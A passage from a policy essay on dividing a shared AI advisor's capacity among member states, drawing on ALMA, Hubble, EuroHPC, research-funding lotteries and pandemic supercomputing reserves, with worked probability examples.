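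In the example consortium, A pays the most and would have one of the least crowded quotas. It requests 1.7 times its share, while E requests five times its share. A bank with offices in both A and E would do better to send its question through A, and A's officials might then get to read it. The consortium could borrow ALMA's test and assign each question to the member where the asker does most of its work. That test would be harder to apply to a multinational company than to an astronomer with two jobs, and it wouldn't stop one member from asking on another's behalf.

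### Payments in kind and the host's share

Members may also want to pay with things other than money, such as computing time, data or staff to check answers. Someone then has to put a price on them, and a member gains if its contribution looks larger than it is. If a member's true share of all contributions is $p$ and it adds a false amount equal to a fraction $x$ of the true total, its share becomes

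$$\frac{p+x}{1+x}.$$

If B pays half its 20 per cent in machine time and values that time at twice its real worth, then $p$ is 0.2, $x$ is 0.1, and B's grant rises from 200 units to 273. Because the consortium has no more capacity than before, A's grant falls from 520 to 473 and E's from 50 to 45.

ESO's *Introducing the new Policy for Guaranteed Time Observations on ALMA* (2021) describes a policy that suggests one way to contain this. Europeans decide how much a contribution is worth and reward it with hours from Europe's share, so they lose observing time if they overvalue it. A consortium could likewise let each member reward its own universities and companies out of its own quota. For contributions from the members themselves, independent valuers could use the price the consortium would pay for the same thing elsewhere. That works for standard computing but not for, say, secret economic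 data that only one member has.

Hosting is a contribution in kind too. Chile gets its 10 per cent in return for the use of its skies and the legal privileges it gives the observatories. This share has been valuable to Chilean science. In ALMA's first eight rounds, Chilean-led teams won 6,670 hours for 849 proposals, according to ALMA's *Astronomic research in Chile*.

A flat share for the host can exceed what the host needs. If D hosted the advisor and received 10 per cent before the members divided the rest in proportion to their payments, D would be entitled to 172 units, but it has requested only 150. The consortium could offer a smaller host share, or pay D rent and leave the quotas unchanged.

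Physical control of the machines is probably worth more to a host country than any quota. In June 2026, the US government's order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 led Anthropic to cut off users everywhere within days. If the advisor's machines were all in one country, that country's government could cut off the other members in the same way, whatever shares the treaty promised.

### A proposal that shares out votes

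The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. His plan, presented in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), draws heavily on Intelsat. He stresses that many of its details are probably wrong and offers it as something concrete to criticise.

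The United States would put up 52 per cent of the equity. Eight other founders would hold 15 per cent between them: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The plan reserves 10 per cent for all countries in good standing, including non-members that agree not to train frontier models. It would divide half of this reserve equally among those countries and half according to population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

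Only countries could vote, and their votes would be proportional to their equity. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including deploying the model and releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

MacAskill gives the United States a majority to make the plan politically feasible. The United States would be unlikely to accept much less, because its most likely alternative is to dominate AI without the other members. The second condition on major decisions gives the other founders some control.

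But these percentages don't determine how to divide the system's capacity. Countries in good standing that stayed outside the project would get cheap, restricted access, but the plan doesn't specify how much they could use or who would go first when demand exceeded capacity. Founders would have no guaranteed number of questions either.

This matters because a share of votes works differently from a share of questions. In the example consortium, A has 52 per cent of the votes, so it would win every simple-majority decision however the others voted. If decisions needed two-thirds of the votes, A could win with B or C, but not with only D and E, because the three together have 65 per cent. D and E would therefore never change the result under either rule, although they pay 13 per cent of the budget. Under a contribution-weighted share of questions, they would get 80 and 50 units every quarter.

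MacAskill's second condition would help D and E. If all five members were founders, a major decision would need the support of at least four, so D and E could block it together. They should therefore insist that any change to the quotas count as a major decision. Otherwise A could grant them 130 units in the treaty and vote to take those units away the following year.

The plan also includes measures to limit the host's power. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but leaders of every founding country could shut them down with a kill switch. If the technology allowed it, the founders would each hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. The kill switches could stop a host from using the system alone, but they couldn't restore the other members' access.

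### The European Future AI Initiative

Seven European states have begun to pool computing for AI research without settling how to divide it. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission, as Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced. The initiative is to be a non-profit research laboratory that combines public computing with private investment.

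The seven states are considering whether to provide 100 million hours a year on graphics processors for five years, according to the news site Libnanews. That is equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. The launch document didn't specify how the hours would be split among the states or which sites would supply them. An hour on an old processor can be worth much less than an hour on a new one, and large experiments need many processors in the same place, so a promise of hours alone doesn't settle how much computing the states would provide or whether it could be used for large experiments.

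The states plan to pool their capacity in a consortium that will own the laboratory. The laboratory will choose research projects and divide the computing among them. The states might therefore have no national quotas. A state that supplied more hours would then have no claim to more research. An advisory committee is to help write the rules for allocating the public resources. Its researchers and entrepreneurs sit in a personal capacity, which may make it easier for them to favour merit over national shares.

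The initiative will also have to deal with contributions in kind. Its private partners, which include the American chipmaker AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, have pledged €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. According to Libnanews, the launch statement doesn't give each company's share or say how much cash the laboratory will receive. If the initiative ever gave companies access in proportion to their pledges, it would first have to decide what an hour of AMD's computing time was worth.

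The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027. Its purpose is research rather than advice, but its allocation rules could become a useful precedent for a shared advisor.

### Should payment buy access?

A good argument for payment-based shares is that they encourage members to fund more capacity. Suppose an extra million euros buys $k$ more advisor units. If members receive units in proportion to payment, whoever pays the million gets all $k$ units and nobody else loses any. If the consortium divides capacity by demand, E gets only an eighth of the units its money adds. E would then contribute more only if a unit were worth at least eight times its cost, and even A would need a unit to be worth at least 2.2 times its cost.

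Payment-based shares also let members plan ahead. If members choose their own questions, as EuroHPC's states choose their own users, nobody has to show a secret question to a rival's reviewers. ALMA's version doesn't provide this secrecy because reviewers still rank every request together.

Large payers may also refuse to join without such shares, but the strength of this argument depends on what they could get by themselves. Suppose a fraction $F$ of the consortium's budget goes on building the advisor, and the rest pays for answers. If the full budget buys 1,000 units, a member that pays a fraction $p$ could spend the same money alone and get

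$$1000 \times \frac{p-F}{1-F}$$

units, or none if its money wouldn't cover the cost of building. If $F$ is zero, A can get 520 units alone and has no reason to accept fewer unless it values the partnership for something else. If $F$ is 40 per cent, A can get only 200 units alone. It would then do better even under equal treatment, which gives it 212.5. A could still bargain for more, since the other four would get only about 133 units between them without it, but it couldn't claim that 212.5 units left it worse off than going alone.

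The main objection is that ability to pay is a poor guide to need. E gets 50 units whether it has an epidemic or a quiet year, and A gets 520 whether or not its last hundred questions are worth asking. A might reply that it pays more because it is larger, so each answer helps more people. That is a fair point for questions about public health or pensions, but a weaker one if A pays more because it is richer per head.

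ESO's member states pay by one rule and receive access by another. They pay in proportion to their GDP (Barcons, 2024, *ESO policies and practices on access to observing tima and data*), but ALMA gives Europe a single quota of observing time, and European astronomers compete for it on merit. A small country with excellent astronomers can therefore win a larger share of the time than its share of the payments. However, states sharing an advisor might be rivals in a way that ESO's members are not in astronomy, and a large payer might be less willing to subsidise a neighbour's trade negotiations than its astronomy.

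Answers are easy to copy, so keeping E from reading one that A has paid for saves none of the advisor's capacity. That makes payment a weak reason to exclude E from answers that A doesn't need to keep secret. A consortium could let payment decide whose questions the advisor works on and still open the non-secret answers to everyone after a month.

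## Drawing lots among requests of similar merit

Quotas set how much each member gets, but reviewers still have to choose among requests that look equally good. At ALMA, two reviewers put the same pair of requests in the same order only slightly more often than they would by chance, so luck probably already decides many cases near the cut-off. Some research funders now settle such cases with an open draw.

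### How much to leave to chance

In a full lottery, every eligible request has the same chance and nobody judges its quality. The journalist Daniel Greenberg suggested this for research grants in 1998, but Feliciani, Luo and Shankar knew of no funder that had tried it when they wrote *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation* (2024).

Funders use partial lotteries, in which reviewers remove the weak requests before the draw. At the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, every application that passes a quality check enters the draw. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany let reviewers fund their favourites directly and drew lots among the other good proposals. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to break ties at the funding cut-off.

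In simulations by Feliciani and colleagues, tie-breaking draws gave much the same results as ordinary peer review, including its biases. The results of lotteries like Volkswagen's varied widely with how the direct awards worked. A consortium that agreed to use a lottery would therefore still have to settle most of the design, including whether to draw lots only to break ties and how any direct awards would work.

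A funder can also draw lots for the right to apply, before reviewers judge anything. *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (Times Higher Education, 2025) describes a German foundation that asked applicants only for an outline of up to 1,500 characters at the first stage. Women's chance of success rose by almost a quarter compared with the foundation's earlier procedure. An early draw spares the losers most of the writing, but it can eliminate an excellent idea that no one has judged. It might still appeal to members with confidential questions, because reviewers would never see the questions that lost the draw and so couldn't leak them.

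### The Swiss method for finding ties

The SNSF tried drawing lots for its junior fellowships from 2018 to 2020 and has allowed it in all its schemes since 2021. Heyard, Ott and colleagues set out a statistical method for deciding which requests are too close to rank in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021).

Panel members score each request from 1 (poor) to 6 (outstanding). Some score more strictly than others, so a statistical model estimates each person's strictness and corrects for it. The model then estimates the quality $\theta_i$ of each request, along with how uncertain that estimate is. From these it calculates the chance that any one request is better than any other, and adds up the chances to get an expected rank:

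$$ER_i = 1 + \sum_{k\neq i}\Pr(\theta_k \ge \theta_i).$$

If a request has a 40 per cent chance of being worse than one competitor and a 10 per cent chance of being worse than another, its expected rank is 1.5.

If there is money for seven requests, the provisional funding line is the seventh-best expected rank. For each request, staff then calculate a range that has a 50 per cent chance of containing its true rank. They fund requests whose whole range is better than the line and reject those whose whole range is worse. They draw lots among requests whose range overlaps the line, unless there is enough money for all of them.

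Heyard and colleagues applied this method to the junior fellowship round of February 2020. In medicine, the panel had discussed 14 requests for seven places. The method selected five for funding, rejected five and left four to go into a draw for the remaining two places. The humanities, social science and biology panels needed no draw because there were clear gaps between requests at the funding line.

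Heyard and colleagues called the 50 per cent range a "political choice". Lotteries are controversial, and a wider range would have put more requests into the draw. A consortium would have to negotiate the range, and members who expected to do well with reviewers would want it narrow.

Staff put numbered slips of paper into opaque capsules, and someone draws the capsules one by one from a clear bowl on camera. Applicants learn from their decision letter that lots decided the result. According to SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*, the first draw in its main project scheme, in March 2021, affected only nine of 278 proposals. Rival states might not trust a draw held in one member's capital. Each could instead submit a sealed random number, and software would combine the five numbers to decide the draw. Nobody could steer the result as long as at least one number was truly random and nobody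 could change or withdraw theirs after seeing the others.

A draw with a sharp boundary has a weakness that a hostile reviewer could use. Moving one score can push a request out of the draw altogether. Using real reviews from SNSF and two computer science conferences, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, found that changing one review by one point could shift an applicant's chance by more than 0.3 under existing designs. They propose a chance that rises steadily with the score:

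$$p_i = \min\{1, \max\{0,\; w u_i + b\}\}.$$

Here $u_i$ is the request's average score on a scale from 0 to 1, $w$ sets how steeply the chance rises with the score, and the organisers choose $b$ so that the chances add up to the number of places. With $w = 2$ and $b = -0.6$, a request that scores 0.4 has a 20 per cent chance and one that scores 0.7 has an 80 per cent chance. If four reviewers use the SNSF's six-point scale, each point that one reviewer takes off lowers the request's chance by at most ten percentage points.

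### What happened when funders drew lots

The British Academy, which has the best figures on who applies, has used a draw for its Small Research Grants, worth up to £10,000, since 2022. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose from about 600 a round to over 1,100, and about 60 per cent of applicants pass the quality check. The Academy made 244 awards in the 2025–26 round, a success rate of 19 per cent. If the usual 60 per cent passed the check, about a third of those in the draw won.

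Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage made up 13 per cent of applicants before the change and 19 per cent afterwards. Their share of awards rose from 11 to 17 per cent. Most of this gain came from their larger share of applicants, since their share of awards was two points below it both before and after the change. Everyone in a blind draw has the same chance, so the remaining gap is due to either luck or the quality check.

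To test whether applications would have risen anyway, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowship programmes. They found about 500 additional applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. Emond works for the academy, but the comparison is better evidence than a before-and-after count.

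It is much less clear whether reviewers save time. The academy wanted to reduce their workload, and the director of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps pay for the grants, said the trial had done so. Neither gave a figure in hours. With 1,100 applications instead of 600, total reading time falls only if each application takes less than 55 per cent as long as before. According to CoARA's *Assessment lotteries* (2026), a guide for research funders, a lottery doesn't necessarily save reviewers time, because they still have to sort the proposals. It mainly spares them the final argument over borderline cases.

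The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) uses a draw in 1000 Ideas, a programme for risky research. In *Funding high-risk research*, Anete Vingre describes an evaluation of the programme by her consultancy, Technopolis. Applicants' past citations mattered less than in FWF's ordinary grants, while interdisciplinary and unusual work did better. Citations of the funded work also varied more, and about a quarter of award holders said their project had missed its original aims. Vingre credits the draw with changing what gets funded. But 1000 Ideas also hides applicants' names, asks for risky projects and gives small grants, any of which could have contributed. FWF plans to keep 1000 Ideas as a separate programme, with a draw as an option.

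Applicants seem to accept lotteries. SNSF reports that applicants mostly accepted the results of its pilot, and most of the Austrian award holders understood why FWF used a draw. In the Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), the head of the British Academy reports greater acceptance among rejected applicants. However, this evidence comes mainly from funders and winners. Missing out on a £10,000 grant is also much less serious than getting no answer about a failing bank.

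None of these evaluations assigned applications at random to either a draw or an ordinary panel. Stafford (2025) lists what a proper trial should measure, including the quality and originality of the projects and the time that applicants and reviewers spend. Good figures exist for the number and diversity of applicants, but not for most of the other measures, and CoARA calls the effects of lotteries "largely unknown". The British Academy extended its trial to 2028 partly because three years was too short to see what research the grants produced.

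Draws make it easier to measure what an award achieves, because only luck separates the winners from the losers. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used a New Zealand funding lottery this way in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, which followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. A consortium could similarly compare decisions that members made with and without the advisor's answer, to help judge whether the advisor was worth its cost.

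### Tremblay's proposal for telescopes

The astronomer Grant Tremblay served on the committee that allocated the Webb telescope's first cycle of observing time. In *The JWST Cycle 1 TAC was great, or randomize middle-ranked proposals*, he argued for drawing lots among the middle-ranked requests because he believes a panel can reliably sort requests into only three or four bands of quality. He had no complaint about how the Space Telescope Science Institute ran the committee, and thought every request his panel saw deserved time.

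On his panel's final list, the five requests above the cut-off and the five below it had average scores between 2.25 and 2.72. The two on either side of the cut-off differed by 0.10. On a panel of ten, one person could create that difference by changing a grade by one point.

Tremblay also describes how chance affects the scores. Panelists read the requests weeks before they meet, and by the time of the meeting many remember clearly only the ones they must present. A request's success therefore depends heavily on its lead reviewer, who may be tired or a poor speaker. Well-written requests also come across better, which hurts astronomers whose English is weaker. A Finnish study cited by Heyard and colleagues supports his doubts about meetings. Two panels judged the same grant proposals, and their agreement after discussion was only 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging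 the external reviewers' scores without discussion gave the same figure.

Under Tremblay's plan, panelists would still grade requests alone. The panel would drop a few that everyone graded badly and set aside a few that everyone graded well. It would then meet once, for a few hours, to check both groups. Most requests would fall in neither group, and a random number generator would choose among them.

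He raises several problems himself. Applicants would only need to be good enough to enter the draw, so they might ask for more time than they needed or flood the committee with requests. The observatory would have to adjust the draw for clashing targets and scheduling, and might adjust it so much that people were ranking requests again. Random selection might also break US federal law.

No telescope or computing centre appears to have adopted a lottery. The consultant Alison Hatt interviewed representatives of a dozen shared research facilities and recommended partial lotteries to them. According to Physics Today's *Research facilities strive for fair and efficient time allocation* (2024), none had adopted one, though Hatt found them more receptive than she had expected. In 2026, Hubble and ALMA were still using ranked lists. The evidence on lotteries therefore comes from grants, where funders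 don't have to fit winners into an observing schedule.

### Equal claims, bad reasons and wasted information

The philosopher John Broome argues that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If several people have equal claims to something they can't share, a lottery at least gives each of them an equal chance. This reasoning applies fairly well to questions, because half an answer about a currency peg is useless. But member A, which pays 52 per cent, would probably say that its claim is stronger than E's. If A is right, Broome's principle implies a weighted draw.

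Drawing lots can be useful even when requests aren't equal in merit. Feliciani and colleagues cite the argument that a draw keeps bad reasons, such as bias, out of a decision. A panel choosing between two good questions might favour an ally's without admitting it, and a draw prevents that. But a draw also excludes good reasons, so it makes sense only where bad reasons are likely to do more harm than good ones can offset.

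The sociologist Lambros Roumbanis, in *New Arguments for a pure lottery in Research Funding* (2023), objects that partial lotteries still make applicants write proposals and still let biased reviewers reject them before the draw. He would give universities much more money to spend as they choose and distribute the rest by pure lottery. His criticism applies to a consortium, where a reviewer from a rival member could mark a question down to keep it out of the draw. But a pure lottery would give a trivial question the same chance as one about an epidemic.

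The main objection to any lottery is that it throws away what reviewers know. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove that if a funder knows exactly how review scores relate to quality, some fixed choice does at least as well as a draw. A draw's expected result is an average over the possible choices, and the best of those choices can't be worse than the average. For example, if one request has a 51 per cent chance of being better than another, picking it is better than tossing a coin.

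The loss from drawing lots depends on the correlation $r$ between scores and true merit among the requests in the pool. If both are roughly normally distributed, choosing by score gives a fraction $r$ of the improvement that perfect judges could make over a draw. At $r = 0.2$, drawing lots gives up a fifth of the possible improvement, which might be acceptable in exchange for less bias and shorter meetings. At $r = 0.7$, the loss would be too large. The correlation is usually lower among requests of similar quality, so it makes sense to keep the pool narrow.

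Funders rarely know how scores relate to quality, so Goldberg and colleagues also consider a funder that knows only a range of possible quality for each request. If two requests' ranges overlap and only one can be granted, any fixed choice could be wrong, while a coin toss has an even chance of picking the better request, whichever it is. A funder that wants to protect itself against the worst case should therefore randomise, while one that trusts its scores and cares about average results should keep ranking.

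### Splitting one request into three tickets

Tremblay's worry about flooding applies to the consortium as well. Suppose it has 30 places for answers of equal size. The best 15 requests get places directly, and 45 others draw for the remaining 15, so each has a one in three chance. One member then splits its request into three. There are now 47 tickets, and the chance that at least one of its three wins is

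$$1 - \frac{32\cdot 31\cdot 30}{47\cdot 46\cdot 45} \approx 0.69.$$

The member has more than doubled its chance, while everyone else's has fallen from 33.3 to 31.9 per cent. The tactic helps only if one part is useful by itself, because the chance that all three win is under 3 per cent. If every applicant did the same, there would be 135 tickets, each applicant's chance of winning anything would fall to about 30 per cent, and reviewers would have three times as much to read.

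Staff could divide one request's chance of winning equally among its three parts, giving each a one in nine chance. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one part won would be about 30 per cent, so splitting the request would gain nothing. But staff would have to notice that the three parts came from the same request, which could be difficult if the questions were sealed.

Setting limits for each member would be easier. Suppose the 45 tickets come from the five members roughly in proportion to the units they request. The last three columns show the average number of places each member would win.

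| Member | Tickets | Equal odds | Nine tickets at most | Odds weighted by payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 6.67 | 3.97 | 7.80 |
| B | 9 | 3.00 | 3.97 | 3.00 |
| C | 7 | 2.33 | 3.09 | 2.25 |
| D | 3 | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| E | 6 | 2.00 | 2.65 | 0.75 |

The cap limits A, but members below it can still gain places by splitting their requests. If E doubled its tickets to 12, it would win 3.53 places on average with equal odds. With the cap, it could enter only nine tickets, but its average would still rise from 2.65 places to 3.65.

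If odds were weighted by payment, E would get 0.75 places on average however many tickets it submitted, because the consortium would divide a fixed total chance among them. But equally good questions would then have very different odds. Each of D's three tickets would have a 40 per cent chance, while each of E's six would have 12.5 per cent. The weighted draw is a contribution-weighted share with the questions picked at random.

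Small members are also more likely to win nothing in a given quarter. With equal odds, this would happen to D about 29 per cent of the time. The consortium could make up for this by raising the odds in the next draw for members that had lost.

### Which questions could go into a draw

Questions that can wait are the best candidates, because a member that loses can try again. Suppose a question has a chance $p$ of winning each quarter and loses a fraction $d$ of its remaining value with each quarter's delay. If the member keeps resubmitting it, the question retains on average

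$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-d)}$$

of its original value. With a one in three chance, a question about pensions that loses 5 per cent a quarter retains 91 per cent. A question about a trade negotiation that loses half its value each quarter retains 50 per cent. A question about a bank run is worthless by the next quarter, so it retains only 33 per cent. Some patient questions would also wait a long time, since one in five would lose four draws in a row. The consortium could guarantee an answer after, say, three losses.

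A draw might also suit long shots, such as a search for an overlooked cause of slow economic growth. Reviewers can't judge well how likely such requests are to produce a useful answer, and a panel would probably prefer safer questions.

Urgent questions and questions that nobody else can answer shouldn't go into a draw. If A loses, it can often turn to its own experts and get a slightly worse answer. E, with an epidemic and no virologists, may have nobody else to ask, so losing could harm it much more. Trying ordinary experts or a cheaper AI model first would help identify such questions. If the answer is poor and the member can't safely wait, reviewers should decide the request on its merits.

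## Reserved capacity for urgent questions

Regular review can be too slow for urgent questions. Hubble's regular round, for example, takes more than three months. Observatories and computing centres have three ways to handle requests that can't wait that long. With a discretionary reserve, the organisers hold back some capacity and a director grants it during the year. With a target of opportunity, a panel approves a request before an event, such as the explosion of a star, and the applicant triggers it when the event happens. With interruption, the organisers stop or postpone someone else's work to make room.

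| Device | Who decides | How fast | Who loses time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary reserve | The director, usually with advice | As fast as the advisers and director can act | All regular applicants, who share a smaller pool |
| Target of opportunity | The regular panel, in advance | No new review once the event happens | Other applicants in that round |
| Interruption | Staff, under rules agreed beforehand | As soon as the running work can stop | Whoever was using the instrument or was next in line |

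Observatories often combine reserved time with rescheduling. A reserve gives the director hours to allocate, but if the telescope is already booked when an urgent request arrives, staff still have to reschedule another observer.

### The director's own time

ALMA's director can award up to 5 per cent of each cycle's observing time, according to the Joint ALMA Observatory's *ALMA Director's Discretionary Time Proposals* (2025). That is roughly 200 hours a year on the main array. An eight-person committee reviews the requests and makes a recommendation to the director, who decides. The committee has two members each from East Asia, Europe and North America, one from Chile and one from the observatory.

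No region has a majority on this committee, however large its share of the telescope. A consortium could copy that by giving each of its five members one seat, but the asker's rivals would see every urgent question. A single independent director who had to justify each decision afterwards would be quicker and more discreet, if the members could agree on a person.

Hubble's director also has discretionary time, which astronomers can request at any point in the year. STScI wants such requests only for observations that nobody could have proposed in the last main round and that can't wait for the next. It discourages requests that a panel has recently rejected. A consortium should adopt both rules, because a member whose question has just been rejected will be tempted to resubmit it as an emergency. The consortium would need an exception for changed facts, since a question about a bank that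 is sound in March may be critical in May if the bank starts to fail.

STScI has stopped holding extra calls between the yearly rounds, and since Cycle 32 it has offered a new category called Discovery Director's Discretionary Time. In Cycle 34, discretionary programmes come with no grant money and usually no period of exclusive access to the data. Cowing (2026) reports in *JWST Users Committee Meeting* that the committee heard presentations in December 2025 on changes to Webb's discretionary time and on target-of-opportunity programmes for the whole community.

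Directors also use this time for planned research, such as STScI's Rocky Worlds programme, which studies planets around small, cool stars. That may be good astronomy, but a consortium director who used the reserve for favourite long studies would have less left for an emergency such as a bank failure. The consortium could avoid this by giving the director a separate, smaller budget for studies that aren't urgent.

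### Approving a question before the emergency

STScI reserves discretionary time for the unexpected. If astronomers expect a type of event within one to three years but don't know exactly when, STScI asks them to apply in the regular round for a target of opportunity. They must state how many times they may trigger the observation. Some approved requests carry over if no such event occurs in the first year, and then take priority over new requests for the same kind of event.

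The observatories strictly limit how often these requests can disrupt the schedule. A target of opportunity counts as disruptive for Webb if the telescope must observe it within 14 days. Hubble's panels can award Webb time to projects that need both telescopes, but only one disruptive Webb observation awarded this way will be carried out per cycle. Requests for Webb to respond within two days must go through Webb's own call. Hubble's panels can also award just one observation on the Chandra X-ray telescope with a turnaround of less than 20 days, and none on XMM-Newton, another X-ray telescope, with a reaction time shorter than five working days.

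A finance ministry could use the same method. In January it might ask the panel to approve the question "Which banks should we support if depositors withdraw a tenth of their money in a day?" The panel would have weeks to judge it, and the ministry could prepare its data while the checkers read the background.

The reserve can also be smaller than the total for all approved questions, because most won't be triggered in a given quarter. Suppose the panel approves ten questions, each requiring 10 advisor units and having a 20 per cent chance of being triggered that quarter. Holding capacity for all ten would take 100 units, but if the triggering events are independent, 40 units are enough in about 97 per cent of quarters.

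Checking the trigger would be harder than in astronomy. Anyone with a suitable telescope can see that a star has exploded, but only the ministry and its banks may know how much money depositors have withdrawn. Where possible, the panel should choose a trigger that outsiders can measure, such as an earthquake's magnitude or a fall in an exchange rate.

### Stopping work that has already started

Chandra counts interruptions of its weekly command schedule rather than observations, and one interruption can include several observations if they are predictable. Under a similar rule, a member could ask a question and its obvious follow-ups in one interruption, which would be less disruptive than returning three times in a week.

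Interrupting an advisor's job would waste little computing time, because software can save the job's state and resume it later. If it saves the state every hour, an interruption wastes half a machine-hour on average, or 0.05 advisor units. But a checker who needs an hour to get back into a difficult file after an interruption loses a whole unit, twenty times as much. The consortium should therefore interrupt machines freely but try to keep a few checkers on work they can easily put down.

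Without compensation, the member whose question happened to be running when an emergency arrived bears the whole loss. The consortium could move the interrupted question to the front of the queue and take the wasted units from the reserve, which spreads the loss across all the members. It could also deduct fewer units for questions whose askers accept interruption. Some Hubble applicants already carry a similar risk. If a programme needs more than six orbits in a row and a fault at the observatory spoils them, STScI won't repeat the observations.

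### Supercomputers in the pandemic

The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium is probably the best example of public computing centres reviewing urgent requests quickly. Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium*, describe how it worked. They helped to run it, but they are frank about its failures.

IBM and others began discussing the consortium on 11 March 2020, and the US president announced it on 22 March. Its members promised free computing and expertise in a simple statement of intent, without formal contracts. The first research proposal arrived on 24 March, and the first project started two days later. By 15 May there were 50 active projects, according to a presentation by the US Department of Energy.

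Scientists first judged each proposal's likely benefit, its feasibility, its need for a supercomputer and the team's experience. A second group, from the organisations supplying the machines, then matched the successful proposals to suitable computers. Getting a team onto its machine typically took another day or two. This speed depended on a system for handling proposals that the National Science Foundation already used for nearly 2,000 requests a year.

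The consortium reviewed more than 200 proposals and supported over 115 projects. By the end of 2021, these projects had produced more than 70 publications, datasets and other products. One project helped identify existing drugs that could block the live virus, and two of its compounds reached clinical trials. Another modelled airflow so that doctors could split a ventilator between patients.

Even so, Brase and colleagues call the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed". Projects closest to patient care did worst. Their teams had less experience with supercomputers, struggled to get patient data and had weak links to front-line medicine. The consortium had no contracts covering private research, so it could support only work that teams were free to publish, which probably shut out useful commercial projects.

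PRACE, a partnership of European computing centres, had a similar experience with its fast-track call. López, Del Debbio and colleagues report in *Lessons learned from urgent computing in Europe* (2021) that reviewers finished in a few days, whereas the regular process takes five months. PRACE received 80 applications in four months and accepted fewer than half. It awarded half a billion processor-core hours, a fifth of what it awards in a regular call.

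When López and colleagues wrote, they could not yet measure the effect on the pandemic, but they doubted that results would come fast enough to meet the immediate need. Epidemiology might have helped soonest, but its software was among the least ready for supercomputers. So fast review didn't guarantee a useful answer in time. A consortium of states would have to prepare data, contracts and staff before a crisis, and rehearse using them.

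Even two days might be too slow for some questions to a shared AI advisor. If a bank fails on a Friday evening, a finance ministry has about 64 hours before business resumes on Monday morning. The COVID-19 consortium's first project took 48 hours to get started, and the same delay would leave the ministry about 16 hours.

The US National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) says that moving machines to pandemic research delayed other science and added to the staff's workload. The size of these effects is hard to judge, partly because the consortium did not centrally record how much computing each project used.

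### Who can declare an emergency?

The council's report proposed a permanent reserve to replace this improvisation. A programme office would write the criteria for when an emergency starts and ends, and a separate federal body would approve activating the reserve. The office could also ask that body to act in an unforeseen crisis, and would hold at least one exercise a year.

This division of powers would suit a shared advisor, because the people who use the reserve wouldn't decide whether there is an emergency. Criteria for ending an emergency matter just as much, since without them a member could keep its priority for months after the danger had passed.

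EuroHPC used to let its governing board grant a small percentage of computing time without a call in emergencies and for strategic European projects (EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, 2021). Under the regulation adopted in July 2021, its executive director must give crisis managers direct access if the EU asks, according to the Council of the European Union. The same applies to services that the EU considers essential in a health, climate or other emergency, and to cases that it considers essential for its security and defence.

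The director has no choice under this rule, and the article itself sets no limit on how much time the EU can take. The rule applies to the EU's share of each machine, so researchers who compete for that share would presumably lose time while the states kept theirs. The rule provides time quickly, but it works because the funder with the emergency power is mostly taking time it paid for. If A had the same power over a whole advisor, D and E could lose their capacity whenever A declared a security problem.

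### How many units to hold back

Suppose urgent questions cost 10 advisor units each and an average of four arrive in a quarter, at random. If $N$ is the number that arrive and $\lambda$ is the average, the chance that a reserve large enough for $k$ questions falls short is

$$\Pr(N>k) = 1 - e^{-\lambda}\sum_{j=0}^{k}\frac{\lambda^j}{j!}.$$

| Reserve, units | Quarters in which it falls short | Urgent questions it can't cover | Average units unused |
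|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 37% | 20% | 8 |
| 50 | 21% | 10% | 14 |
| 60 | 11% | 5% | 22 |
| 80 | 2% | 0.8% | 40 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 60 |

A reserve of 40 units matches average demand but falls short in more than a third of quarters. A 5 per cent reserve, like ALMA's, would be 50 units here. A reserve of 80 units would make shortages rare, but about half of it would go unused in a typical quarter.

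The right size for the reserve depends on how much more an urgent answer is worth than an ordinary one. If unused units go to waste and an urgent unit is worth $v$ ordinary units, adding room for another question makes sense as long as $\Pr(N>k)$ is at least $1/v$. The best reserve is 60 units at $v = 5$ and 70 at $v = 10$. A reserve of 80 would be justified only if urgent units were worth about 20 times as much as ordinary ones.

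The consortium could avoid wasting unused units, however, by releasing part of the reserve as the quarter passes. Halfway through, only two more urgent questions would be expected on average, and 50 units would keep the risk of a shortage below 2 per cent. If nobody had touched an 80-unit reserve by then, the director could release 30 units to ordinary requests. With a month left, 40 units would be enough.

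Questions must be ready to use the released units. STScI approves up to 1,500 gap-filling Hubble snapshots in a cycle but expects to carry out only about a third. A consortium could likewise approve a list of small questions without promising to answer them all. Carrying unused units into the next quarter would be much less practical, because checkers' unused time can't be saved for later.

The table assumes that emergencies arrive independently, but they often won't. If one crisis instead occurs per quarter on average and each produces four questions, average demand is the same, but 80 units are too few in 8 per cent of quarters instead of 2. But members caught in the same crisis may ask much the same thing, so one answer could serve them all. PRACE's committee avoided supporting overlapping projects in 2020, though López and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour the first proposal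 on a topic over a better one that arrived later.

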